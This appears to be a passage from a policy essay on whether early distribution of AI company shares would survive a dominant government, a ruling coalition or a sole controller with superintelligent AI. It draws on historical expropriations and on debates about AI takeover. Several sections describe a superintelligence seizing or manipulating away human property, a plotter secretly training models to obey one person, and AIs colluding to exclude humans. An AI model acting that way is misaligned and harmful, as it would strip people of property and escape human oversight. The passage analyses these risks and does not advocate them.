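The calculation assumes that newcomers take 1% of everything the original owners have, including their old wealth. If newcomers take 1% only of the growth on the owners' capital, each doubling of the economy reduces the owners' share by half a percent, and the share takes about 138 doublings to fall to half. If newcomers take half of the growth, the owners' share falls below half by the third doubling. How much newcomers take therefore matters far more than whether they take anything, and nobody knows how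 much they would take in an economy that AI had transformed.

A smaller share can be worth more if the economy grows. Suppose the economy grows by 5% each year and the original owners lose 1% of their share each year. After 69 years they own half of an economy that is 29 times as large, so they are about 14 times as rich as at the start. In the harsher case, where newcomers take half of all growth, the owners' wealth still rises by 50% every time the economy doubles.

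This reply works for somebody who wants income, provided the original holding was large enough. Shares worth $183 at the start would now be worth about $2,650. The reply does little for somebody who wants influence, because the power of shareholder votes and political spending depends on how much a person has compared with everyone else. Income also buys less of some things when others are much richer, so newcomers could outbid the original owners for homes in the most desirable places.

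Owning a wider range of assets slows the loss, but it mainly protects income. A fund that also bought into private companies would capture more of the growth that an ordinary index fund misses. But small stakes in thousands of companies give their owners little influence over any of them, unless a manager combines the votes of many people.

Regularly renewed claims can also preserve influence if the shares carry votes. Suppose the public owns 20% of all companies and loses 1% of that stake each year. A yearly levy of 0.25% of everyone else's shares would exactly replace the loss, since both equal 0.2% of the total. Altman's proposed yearly tax in shares would have worked this way and also reached new companies, but only while developers were too weak to refuse to pay.

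## Whether any claim survives a controller of all enforcement

Every defence against tunnelling or dilution depends on a court, and courts depend on the state to enforce their orders. Shareholders have no such protection against the state itself. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995), by the political scientist Barry Weingast, starts from the dilemma that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it.

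His answer was to divide power. He argued that federalism helped markets grow in England and the United States by limiting how much wealth the state could confiscate. If several governments compete, an owner who distrusts one can move to another's territory, so each has a reason to respect property.

A sole controller has no competitors, which leads to a simple argument that no claim would bind one:

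1. A claim binds an unwilling person only if somebody can enforce it against them.
2. A sole controller commands everyone and everything that could enforce a claim.
3. So nobody can enforce a claim against an unwilling sole controller.
4. A claim therefore lasts under a sole controller only while the controller chooses to honour it.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the first two statements. The second is true by definition, though it is debatable whether anyone could ever fit the definition. If a shared off-switch or an AI executor could work against the controller's wishes, the controller would not command all enforcement. Such devices might therefore prevent anyone from gaining sole control, but they can't restrain someone who already has it.

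The first statement applies only to unwilling people. Many people pay debts out of habit or conscience, even when nobody could make them pay. Some property might therefore survive, but the argument does prove that what shareholders received would depend on what the controller wanted rather than on the terms of their shares.

### What a ruler loses by seizing

A ruler who thinks only about costs and benefits seizes a holding if

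*G* > *C* + *L* + *W*

Here *G* is the ruler's gain from the holding, *C* is the cost of seizing it, *L* is the value of the cooperation the ruler loses afterwards, and *W* is the value the ruler places on avoiding harm to the owners and other people.

Suppose a government could seize AI shares worth $100 billion. Police work, lawsuits and protests would cost it $10 billion. Frightened investors would build fewer factories and lenders would charge more, which would cost another $75 billion. If the government also treats each dollar the owners lose as a loss of 20 cents to itself, *W* is $20 billion. The three terms add up to $105 billion, which is more than the shares are worth, so the government does not seize them.

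If AI systems later take over the policing, and the government no longer needs the investors, *C* might fall to $1 billion and *L* to $5 billion. The total would then be only $26 billion, and the government would seize the shares. It would hold back only if it valued each dollar the owners lost at 94 cents or more of its own money.

Real rulers also have choices between seizing everything and seizing nothing. A special tax of 30% might provoke much less resistance than a full seizure. Rulers can also misjudge the terms. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives the example of the Bolsheviks, who nationalised Russian industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. Lenin expected Russia to become the greatest state in the world within six months. Instead, as Assadi told Daniel Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, industrial output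 fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia's civil war caused part of the collapse, but Lenin had clearly put *L* far too low.

### Replacing workers, soldiers and lenders

The Bolsheviks needed peasants to sow next year's crop. A government that seizes a software company today has a similar problem, because the company's engineers may resign within a month. If AI systems wrote the software, the government would get the models and the data centres, and production could continue without interruption. Similarly, investors' fear of seizure matters only as long as growth depends on their savings.

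Soldiers and officials account for much of *C*. Today, an order to empty ten million share accounts would pass through thousands of clerks, police officers and judges. Some would refuse, others would tell a journalist, and the ruler would have to bargain with the rest or threaten them. Automated systems could carry out the order in an afternoon without anyone hearing of it beforehand. Systems designed to obey the law would keep *C* high only if the ruler couldn't replace them.

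Lenders charge higher interest to a government that has broken its promises. If a government owes $30 trillion and its interest rate rises by one percentage point, it will pay an extra $300 billion a year once it has refinanced all its debt. That would deter most governments from seizing $500 billion of shares. But a government that could finance itself from AI profits wouldn't need to borrow, much as Chad stopped needing the World Bank once its oil was flowing.

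The gain from seizure would probably grow at the same time. If AI companies came to produce most of the world's income, *G* would be far larger than it has been for any oil company or railway. So the first three terms all shift against shareholders.

Even after a government automates at home, a rival state with its own AI could still impose sanctions, seize property in return or go to war. The government escapes that part of *C* only if it gains a decisive advantage.

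The effect of automation on *W* is harder to predict. A ruler who no longer depends on ordinary people may stop thinking about them, but generosity costs a very rich ruler little.

### Valid title against an unwilling state

The condition is easiest to test on a dominant government, one that can overpower anyone inside its territory but still has to deal with foreign states, lenders and its own judges. Such governments have often faced people with valid legal claims.

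In 1918 the United States sold war bonds that promised repayment in gold coin of the weight then in use. Congress cancelled such promises in public and private debts in June 1933, and the government then cut the dollar's gold content by about 41%. John Perry, who owned a $10,000 bond, asked for the original weight of gold or its equivalent in the new dollars, $16,931.25, but the Treasury would pay only $10,000.

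In *Perry v. United States* (1935), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Congress had no power to break the government's own promise, but Perry still lost by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that Perry had shown no actual loss. The government itself had by then barred private citizens from keeping gold coin or selling it abroad, so Perry couldn't have profited from the gold, and $10,000 still bought as much as before.

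President Roosevelt had drafted a radio address explaining why he wouldn't comply if ordered to pay. A few months after the ruling, Congress withdrew the government's consent to further lawsuits over gold clauses. Lenders didn't punish the Treasury much either. Its long-term bonds yielded an average of about 3.1% in 1934 and 2.8% in 1935, although the Depression was keeping all interest rates low.

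Perry got $10,000, and the court heard the case. But when the sum at stake was large enough, a written promise and a favourable reading of the Constitution did not get it paid.

Norway's wealth fund still legally owns its Russian shares but can do almost nothing with them. They were worth about 27 billion kroner at the end of 2021, according to Norges Bank's *The Government Pension Fund Global's investments in Russia*. On 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion of Ukraine, Norway's finance ministry ordered a freeze and asked Norges Bank for a plan to sell. However, the Russian bank that handled the fund's shares came under sanctions and could no longer settle trades. In BNN Bloomberg's *Norway Fund Says Russia Exit Held Up by Sanctions on Its Bank*, the fund's deputy chief executive called the situation "deadlocked" because the fund could not sell, buy or vote.

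By June 2024 the fund valued the shares at 1.5 billion kroner, about 6% of the earlier figure. Dividends had kept arriving, but in roubles and into an account at Russia's securities depository. In a later update under the same title, Norges Bank put that balance at about 3.2 billion kroner, roughly twice the estimated value of the shares. Russian countermeasures and Western sanctions had both tightened, and the bank still couldn't draw up a general plan to sell the shares.

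Norway remained the owner of its shares, including a stake in VK, a social media company that The Barents Observer accuses of helping the Kremlin censor its critics. Norway and its allies caused some of the deadlock, but a government that hosted an AI developer could produce the same result deliberately. It could leave foreign shareholders on the register, pay their dividends into an account they couldn't use, and truthfully deny having expropriated anyone.

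Russia did expropriate the owners of Yukos, the oil company that had earlier diluted Kenneth Dart's stakes. The authorities arrested its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and then broke up the company. The state oil company Rosneft ended up with Yukos's largest production business at a discount of more than 60%, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets* (2026). In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to three companies that had been Yukos's majority shareholders.

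Russia fought the award in the Dutch courts and lost its final appeal in October 2025, by which time interest had raised the debt above $65 billion. Associated Press' *Dutch Supreme Court rejects Russia's final appeal in $50B Yukos case* (2025) quotes the head of the shareholders' holding company, who promised to pursue Russian state assets worldwide until Russia had paid every penny. By March 2026, the shareholders had collected about $1.9 million, or roughly $1 for every $34,000 owed, largely by selling vodka trademarks.

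The Yukos shareholders are still trying to collect their award. In March 2026, London's High Court allowed them to pursue Russian assets in Britain, and Russia appealed. Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* reports that in October the Court of Appeal ordered Russia to put up nearly £1 million in security because of a "real risk" that it wouldn't pay if it lost. Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case* reports that an American court asked the shareholders why their case there shouldn't wait for the decision in a similar one.

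Two of the three companies are also asking Belgian courts for access to Russian assets at Euroclear, a large securities depository, according to ПРАЙМ's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026). Success there could improve their chances of recovery, but OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, considers a full recovery unlikely because the sum is so large and Russia obstructs attempts to seize its property abroad.

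Russia also lost little cooperation over the seizure at the time. In 2006, less than two years after acquiring Yukos's main business, Rosneft raised more than $10 billion by selling shares in Moscow and London to buyers who knew the oil fields had been seized from Yukos.

Unlike most claimants, Yukos's former owners could afford lawyers for two decades and could apply to courts in countries that Russia doesn't control. A citizen with $183 of AI shares couldn't afford those lawyers, and if a sole controller commanded every court, nobody would have an independent court to apply to.

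### When a small group holds the force

A ruling coalition falls between a dominant government and a sole controller. Its members together control all enforcement, but each needs the others.

Suppose five commanders each control a fifth of the world's automated forces, and any three can overpower the other two. Together the five own 80% of the economy, and everyone else owns 20%. Outsiders can't stop the commanders from taking that 20%, and if they split it equally, each gains 4% of the economy.

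But each commander has to wonder whether three colleagues who had just helped cancel a billion people's titles might cancel two more. A commander who fears this has a selfish reason to defend outsiders' property, because the same rules protect everyone. The coalition could calm that fear by agreeing on a clear rule about who may own property, for example only people who command forces. The commanders would then feel safe from one another only if they all trusted that the rule wouldn't change.

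Bostrom relies partly on this kind of self-interest. He wants political and business elites at home and abroad to buy shares in an AGI company so that they will oppose any attempt to confiscate it. Multinational companies do something similar when they build expensive infrastructure in a country with unreliable courts and bring in prominent local families as co-investors.

Shared ownership protects the company better than it protects the other shareholders, though. If the five commanders own 20% of an AI company and the public owns the rest, a seizure of the whole company would hurt all of them, but cancelling only the public's shares would make each commander's stake five times as large. The public is safer if the commanders can't cancel its shares without casting doubt on their own.

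Outsiders might also live on philanthropy, the lowest step in Trammell and Ho's ordering, if any owner who stopped giving lost the other owners' help. But the owners could renegotiate that arrangement without giving the recipients a say.

A coalition may also shrink. If three of five commanders expel the other two, the remaining three become richer, but any two of them may then turn on the third, so outsiders' claims are secure only while the balance of power among the commanders holds.

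### Would property outlast superintelligence?

In 2026 several writers on AI disagreed about whether human property would survive superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is naive to believe that it would. Lermen argues that property titles are entries in government databases and have always been backed by somebody's power. If a chief executive had built a superintelligence that served only its maker, the board could not remove that person by citing its legal right to do so.

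Lermen adds that a superintelligence could take people's property without breaking any law by persuading them to sign it away, since humans would be outmatched in any negotiation. And if many AIs found it useful to respect one another's property, they would have no obvious reason to include humans in the agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, compared human property law in that situation to an ownership claim written in crayon and waved at the sea.

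Lermen and Yudkowsky are thinking mainly of an AI that no human controls. A shareholder would be in much the same position if the sole controller were a person with an obedient AI, except that a person is more likely to have some sympathy for other people.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, agrees that property might not survive but thinks the possibility that it will deserves to be taken seriously. He doubts that one person could seize everything, and imagines OpenAI's Sam Altman trying. Altman would have to dismiss the staff responsible for alignment, replace them with obedient and extremely competent people, and spend months retraining every important model without anyone alerting the government. OpenAI would also need a lead over every other company and country combined.

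Alexander notes that members of OpenAI's earlier alignment teams criticised Altman, left and founded competitors, so the staff seem unlikely to help with a coup. He compares such a plot to a hospital director trying to get the staff to poison 1% of the patients. A plotter would therefore need allies among business leaders and officials. Most of these allies would already be rich, and the group would have little time to invent a replacement for money and shares, so the existing economic order might survive.

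Critics in the same exchange replied that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people. They also argued that a company's whole staff might cooperate against the rest of the world, or that a plot could consist of steps that each looked harmless. For example, the company might promise that its models will follow a published document while one person quietly keeps the ability to change it.

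Alexander's reply is strongest while people still train and test AI systems. If AI systems trained and tested their successors, a plotter would have fewer colleagues to win over. Alexander considered this possibility but thought it required implausible assumptions about who would have access to what.

Even if he is right, he has shown only that a coalition is more likely than a sole controller. In the AI 2027 ending he cites, a small committee controls the AIs. Money still exists and many investors become extremely rich, but they all rank below the committee. Shares would keep their value because the committee chose not to abolish them.

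An elected government might not preserve large fortunes either. In an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander thought it pretty likely that governments would stay in charge and that voters would lose patience with immortal, unemployed plutocrats. A high enough tax on wealth would eventually make everyone equal. A large shareholder could then lose nearly everything even if the courts still worked, though a person with an average holding would lose nothing.

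### Whether AIs would defend what humans own

Assadi thinks AIs would protect human property if the law let them earn wages and own things. (Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.) Assadi compares this to Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the Constitution and take it, and they could also defeat Alaska in a war. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would then fear being next and would stop working and investing. AIs with savings would have the same reason not to rob humans.

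Filan, who interviewed Assadi, doubted the comparison because Alaskans produce things that other Americans want, whereas humans might eventually produce nothing. AIs could agree that only those who still do useful work may own property, and an AI with a job would have no reason to feel threatened by this rule.

Assadi answered that every AI eventually becomes obsolete. A model that expects to be useful for five years and to live on its investments for fifty wouldn't want a rule that let others take everything it owns in year six. This is a good answer if AIs care what happens to their savings after they stop working, but it is weaker if developers can keep upgrading an AI so that it never becomes obsolete. Filan suspected that AIs would be easier to upgrade than humans, and Assadi wondered why people couldn't be upgraded too.

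The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related case for bringing AIs into existing legal and economic systems. Humans will start with nearly all the chips, capital and factories. An AI company could in theory build its own civilisation in a desert, but it would grow faster if it leased car factories from humans and obeyed their laws. Companies that did so would outcompete the ones that left, as long as the laws weren't too burdensome.

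Patel compares AIs to American workers with six-figure salaries, who give up about a fifth of their income to support older people. Most pay because it is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw, not out of love for strangers, and they might well leave if the tax were 99%.

The comparison leaves out that the elderly do well partly because they vote and because nearly every worker expects to grow old. AIs would not expect to become human. A commenter on Patel's essay also objected that hardly any group in history has kept its political power after losing its economic power. Trammell and Ho's point that rich countries already support people who can't work has the same problem.

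None of these three replies applies to a sole controller. Assadi says that a single AI able to overpower humanity and rebuild the economy by itself would have no reason not to steal everything, because no other agents would be left to learn from its example. Patel excludes the case of a single superintelligence at the start. Trammell and Ho's reply relies on wealthy taxpayers enforcing the rules against one another, which requires more than one of them.

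Assadi considers the dangerous case unlikely. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own programs without needing more chips, at 5–10%. That is still high when people could lose everything they own, and the estimate doesn't cover every route to sole control. For example, a government could slowly absorb one developer after another.

History gives Assadi some support at the other two levels. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors took everything from the people they conquered. Nineteenth-century Tasmania is the clearest case he knows of in which total expropriation benefited the conqueror. The gap in technology there was enormous, and the British arrived suddenly. He concludes that humans would be in most danger from a unified and very powerful society of AIs that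 appeared all at once. Such a society would closely resemble a sole controller.

### What a sole controller might still pay

Under a sole controller, *C* and *L* fall to almost nothing. Whether anyone else keeps property then depends on how much the controller wants the property and cares about other people.

The controller might have little desire to take what others own. Suppose the controller owns 999 units of wealth and the rest of humanity owns one. If the controller values wealth by its square root, as the ten developers did, taking the last unit raises the controller's utility from 31.61 to 31.62, a gain of less than 0.02. Everyone else, treated as a single household with the same tastes, would lose 1 unit of utility. A controller who gave other people's welfare only 2% of the weight of their own would let them keep their wealth.

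Bostrom's argument that slight generosity could be enough amid vast wealth fails if the controller doesn't tire of wealth. A controller who wanted to fill the universe with as many monuments as possible would value the thousandth unit of wealth as much as the first, and would share it only if they cared about other people as much as about the monuments. Bostrom also points out that many people want to be richer than others, not just rich, and no amount of growth can satisfy everyone who wants that. There might also be other claimants to the resources of space.

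His version of the argument assumes several owners, too. He thinks it plausible that at least one of today's major investors in AI companies is slightly generous. If each of 20 owners independently had a 20% chance of being generous enough, the chance of having at least one such owner would be nearly 99%. With a sole controller, it would be 20%, or perhaps lower, because someone willing to take control of the whole world is probably not a typical investor.

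A generous controller could also change their mind at any time. If the payments had a 1% chance each year of stopping for good, they would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 years and a 5% chance of lasting 300. A controller who wanted to prevent this could build an AI to keep the payments going and give up the power to rewrite it, but they would then no longer be the sole controller.

A controller who decided to give away a thousandth of everything would still need some way to divide it, and could use existing claims because the registers already list names and amounts. The controller wouldn't have to judge eight billion people's merits, and recipients who had planned their lives around their shares would have less to complain about. This is the best argument that an early distribution might matter even under a sole controller, since the shares could still serve as a list of recipients when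 nobody could enforce them.

Giving each person an equal amount is another obvious option besides honoring existing claims. It is at least as simple, and it would please far more people if most of them owned no shares. Lermen argues that an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. In the earlier essay, Alexander imagined a benevolent AI that might equalize wealth at once or let the rich enjoy their status for another generation or two. A less benevolent controller might prefer to reward loyalty.

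A controller who wanted to give everyone the same amount would have less reason to ignore an ownership register that already did so. Equal holdings for everyone in the world therefore seem more likely to survive than shares concentrated among the rich. Equal accounts for Americans alone wouldn't have this advantage, since they would leave out about 96% of humanity.

Income rights also seem more likely to survive than control rights. A controller could let a billion people collect dividends at little cost, but letting them vote on how to use the machines would mean giving up some control. Large private holdings might attract the controller's attention, because their owners could one day become rivals.

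The following table compares the main instruments at each level. It assumes that each instrument was working as intended beforehand.

| Instrument | Dominant government | Ruling coalition | Sole controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of future profits | Courts can enforce it if it is a contract | Pays if the members want it to | A gift |
| Private shares | Usually hold, but less reliably for foreigners or in a crisis | Hold while members fear for their own titles | At most a list for dividing gifts |
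| Public stake or permanent fund | Depends on laws and voters | The members control it | The controller already has it |
| Universal basic capital | Holds while its many owners can vote | Safer if members' own property depends on the same rules | The most natural list, if everyone has an equal amount |
| Payout by smart contract | Sends tokens, but the state can stop people from using them | The same | Tokens buy only what the controller allows |
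| Shared off-switch | Delays a seizure | Useful if no group of members can remove it | None still works |
| AI executor | Follows laws that the government may change | Useful if no group of members can rewrite it | Obeys the controller |

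## Whether early distribution makes a sole controller less likely

A sole controller could ignore any ownership claim, so early distribution would do the most good if it prevented anyone from gaining sole control. A large group of owners might resist a takeover or watch developers more closely, and rivals that owned part of each other might be less afraid of losing the race. But shares could also make governments more lenient with AI companies, or make citizens content with their payments. Nobody has yet tried to seize sole control with AI, so the evidence comes from ordinary companies and from history.

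### Owners as defenders

Bostrom expects politicians to be tempted to confiscate a successful AGI company. American defence contractors have protected themselves from confiscation by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for lost jobs, so it would need other allies. Bostrom therefore wants powerful people at home and abroad to own its shares.

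Some historical evidence suggests that owning shares can turn people against a ruler. In a study of members of England's parliament around the Civil War of the 1640s, the economist Saumitra Jha found that buying shares in overseas companies pushed moderates with no earlier interest in trade to support reform, which helped build a majority for limiting the king's power. But a shareholder facing automated police could not vote against the ruler or raise an army against him, as those members could.

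Large owners also have more incentive and ability to protect their stakes than small ones. Google's 13.4% of Anthropic was worth about $200 billion at the offer price, so a campaign that cut the risk of losing it by one percentage point would be worth about $2 billion to Google. Somebody with ten shares has $830 at stake and almost no influence on the outcome. A public fund could defend the interests of millions of small owners, but probably not against the government that runs it.

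Large owners may have reasons to stay quiet, too. The chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026. Zinner reports that Broadcom already supplied Anthropic with computing equipment and had offered to help finance it. A supplier like this would lose money if a government wrecked the AI company, but could also lose money by quarrelling with whoever took over. A would-be controller could offer such owners a larger stake at the public's expense, and some might accept if they believed the promise.

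Bostrom's argument mainly concerns a government that wants to seize the company. If the company's own leaders were trying to overpower everyone else, its shareholders might expect to profit. Suppose five developers are each worth $1 trillion, and one is about to defeat the others and become worth $8 trillion. Its shareholders' stakes would be worth eight times as much. Even an investor who owned an equal part of all five would gain, because the total would rise from $5 trillion to $8 trillion. Investors would have a financial reason to object only if they thought the winner would stop honouring their shares, and the winner would have a strong reason to reassure them until it was too late to object.

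Separating income from control weakens the coalition further. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines a company with 100 million ordinary shares worth $2 each. A government could buy all of them for $200 million, or take control by buying 51% for $102 million. Porcaro suggests that at Anthropic, the government might seize only the two shares that control the company, the founders' and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's, and pay far less than the company is worth because neither share carries any income.

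The other shareholders might have a weak case for compensation, because Anthropic's legal form already lets its directors put the company's mission ahead of profit. Porcaro acknowledges that a court might be sceptical of such a novel seizure and that engineers could leave. Still, millions of shareholders would be less likely to fight if they had kept every share they bought than if they had just lost them.

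### Noticing a takeover in time

Owners can't resist a takeover they don't know about. A listed company publishes accounts a few times a year, but these cover revenue and spending, so they wouldn't show that somebody had secretly trained a model to obey one person.

Shareholders who did find out would need time to act. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, a Delaware judge fast-tracked the case but still set the trial for three months later. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but only if someone brings them evidence.

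Suppose a developer could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage in 60 days. If its owners took 45 days to notice and another 30 to get a court order, they would be 15 days too late. If an inspector inside the company noticed within a week, the order would arrive with at least 23 days to spare. Giving the owners more shares would not change either result.

People with money at stake can act quickly, but they may back the wrong side. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to quit, and many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued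 OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Within days, a coalition of staff and investors formed and defeated the board that was supposed to oversee the chief executive. Their motives were probably mixed, and an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. They might have behaved differently if they had thought Altman was trying to seize power. But whoever was right, their shares gave them a reason to want the company running normally again.

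### What shareholders can oversee

Selling shares to the public forces a company to reveal more about itself. Bostrom lists disclosure rules, whistleblower protections and activist investors among the reasons AI companies have preferred to stay private. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's voting structure comes from what the company had to disclose before selling shares. These rules would help outsiders even if a few rich investors bought all the shares on offer.

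Votes are a weaker form of oversight because many shareholders, including Anthropic's public ones, have no meaningful voting power. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but casts 61% of the votes, according to Porcaro. Even a government can agree to give up its influence, as LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* notes of the Intel deal.

A non-profit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI but can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. A public body could have similar powers even if it owned less than half of a developer, or none of it.

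Such powers are useful only if the people who hold them have enough information and are willing to act. Stokel-Walker notes that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the safety committee's chair does not. The law professor Ellen Aprill told him that outsiders can't easily judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little. Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee would have to overrule that decision to stop a release.

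Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law also lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over neglect of its mission if they together own shares worth $2 million. At Anthropic's offer price, about 2,410 people with ten shares each would meet that threshold, which is much easier than winning a vote against the founders. But directors only have to balance the mission against other interests, so a judge would rarely overrule an honest decision.

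All of these methods become less useful as AI develops faster. Bostrom compares governing a rapid advance in AI to fighting a military campaign, in which commanders must use their own judgement because nobody can write rules quickly enough. The outcome would then depend heavily on the few people in charge. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, or a board that monitors it continuously. A government could arrange any of these without owning shares in the company.

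A large public stake could remove a safeguard. Bostrom sees an advantage in a private company and a government each holding real power, because either could stop a dangerous project. If the government also controlled the company's board, a president who wanted the project to go ahead would no longer need the company's agreement. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that a president could press companies to serve political goals while claiming to look after the public's investment. The commission in Senator Sanders's bill would guard against this only if it stayed independent of the president.

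### Would a share in a rival calm the race?

Developers and states may cut corners on safety because they fear what happens if they lose. A share in the rival would give the loser some income, but states also want security, which can't be split into shares.

Suppose two states are racing to build AGI. The winner gets income worth 100 and security worth another 100, while the loser gets neither, so winning is worth 200 more than losing. If each state first buys 20% of the other's company, the limit Bostrom suggests for any single country, the winner keeps 80 of the income and the loser gets 20. Winning is now worth 160 more than losing. Even an equal split of the income would leave a gap of 100. If the states valued security at 900, the 20% stakes would reduce the gap only from 1,000 to 960.

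These figures also assume that the winner pays the other shareholders. A state that expected to lose its shares if it lost the race would have as much reason to hurry as it would without them.

Companies have continued to compete despite owning parts of one another. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's IPO, and Google still develops rival models. If Google takes a dollar of profit from Anthropic, its 13.4% stake loses about 13 cents, so Google is about 87 cents better off. Anthropic doesn't seem to be competing any less hard either. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, the core of the business plan in its IPO filing and claims that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. It is impossible to know whether the two would have competed harder without Google's stake.

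Bostrom thinks a country such as China might build its own AGI even if it had invested heavily in American companies and trusted the United States to respect its property, because the United States might refuse to export its best AI and dividends would not make up for military weakness. He considers shares "certainly not enough" at present to make rivals give up their own projects, though they might make those projects slightly smaller or less urgent.

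He can imagine an exception: even great powers might slow down and rely on a project they partly owned if it became overwhelmingly clear that a race was likely to end in catastrophe. They would stop mainly because they feared the technology, but owning shares would mean they lose less by stopping.

Intelsat, the international satellite network, is a useful precedent. Its member countries owned shares and had votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested in the system and used it. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries, and several countries launched their own satellites. Governments would probably be even less willing to depend on foreigners for AGI than for telephone calls.

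Owning shares may influence voters more than generals. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to trade for several weeks. Compared with voters who got none, those who received assets shifted towards parties more supportive of the peace process. A similar effect might make voters in democracies less keen on an AI race, but China's leaders don't have to win competitive elections.

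A government stake could also make rivalry worse. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, argues that people who distrust the governments behind AI companies are likely to want alternatives from their own country. Many people outside the United States already worry about both the American and Chinese governments. A French hospital willing to buy AI from a private American company might hesitate if the American government owned half of that company.

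Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, recommends giving countries outside a leading AGI project both large benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty. Otherwise, it warns, those countries might steal the model, take shortcuts on safety or launch a military strike. Shares could provide some of the benefits, but the assurances would have to come from other measures, such as the arms control agreements and non-aggression pacts that Bostrom suggests adding to his plan.

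### Owning and regulating

Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that public ownership would make corporate influence over the government more likely. They say that if a public fund owned part of Nvidia, the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. In their view, the government would have a reason to loosen rules, suppress competition and push people to use AI even where it does harm.

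The conflict could be sharp under the senator's bill. If a new safety rule cut the value of the bill's $7 trillion fund by 10%, the public would lose $700 billion on paper, perhaps on the day the government announced the rule. A politician who had promised voters a yearly payment might well drop the rule.

Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* warns that AI companies could give up a small stake in exchange for "political indulgence". It recommends firm barriers between the officials who hold the shares and those who regulate the companies or buy their products.

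Sanders and Schneier cite Norway, where they say the government's dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. They give no figures, and the record is mixed. Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil fields since 1991, but it still licenses new drilling. The wealth fund is also an unlikely source of this dependence, because it can own only foreign oil companies, and the state directly holds its two-thirds stake in Equinor, the main Norwegian producer.

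Norway also taxes oil profits at 78%, so its government would depend on oil even if it owned no shares. Sanders and Schneier's preferred alternative, which separates the two aims of public ownership, has a similar problem. They would share the gains by taxing AI companies, for example through an excise on the energy that data centres use. But that tax would raise more money when data centres used more energy, so the government would still profit from growth. The conflict of interest would probably be milder than with share ownership, since the government would lose tax revenue year by year, while a fall in share prices is immediate and public.

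To influence how AI develops, they propose an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions build and run models that private companies have to match or beat to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that public researchers trained on appropriately licensed data. They say it is far more transparent than the leading commercial models but doesn't seriously compete with them on performance. A public model could put competitive pressure on ordinary products, but one that lagged well behind couldn't stop a developer from gaining a decisive advantage.

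Supporters of voting stakes can reply that competitors and tax collectors take no part in a company's decisions about what to build. Senator Sanders wants the public to have enough votes and directors to "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Those directors would not have to put profit first. This partly answers Sanders and Schneier's comparison with public pension funds, whose managers have a legal duty to earn money. But Congress would still be tempted, because it would have more to spend when the shares did well.

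Removing the stakes' voting rights would limit a president's power over the companies, but it would also give up the control that the senator wants. Making the stakes temporary would still leave the conflict in place until the gains from AI arrived, because stakes meant to share those gains would have to last that long. The American government generally planned to hold its earlier stakes, such as those in a failing bank in 1984 and in General Motors in 2009, only until the crisis passed, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. It now has stakes in 40 companies and no exit strategy, according to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*.

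### One favoured developer

There is a safety argument for the single-company version of Bostrom's plan. A developer that finds a serious problem may need to pause, and is less likely to do so if a careless rival is close behind. A government could give one company time to pause by licensing only that company and pressing other countries to ban its competitors.

The company would also have only its host government and shareholders left to check it. Forethought warns that the head of a private AGI project might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them or start ignoring them once the AGI exists. Even if the shareholders stayed in charge, a small part of society would have power over everyone else.

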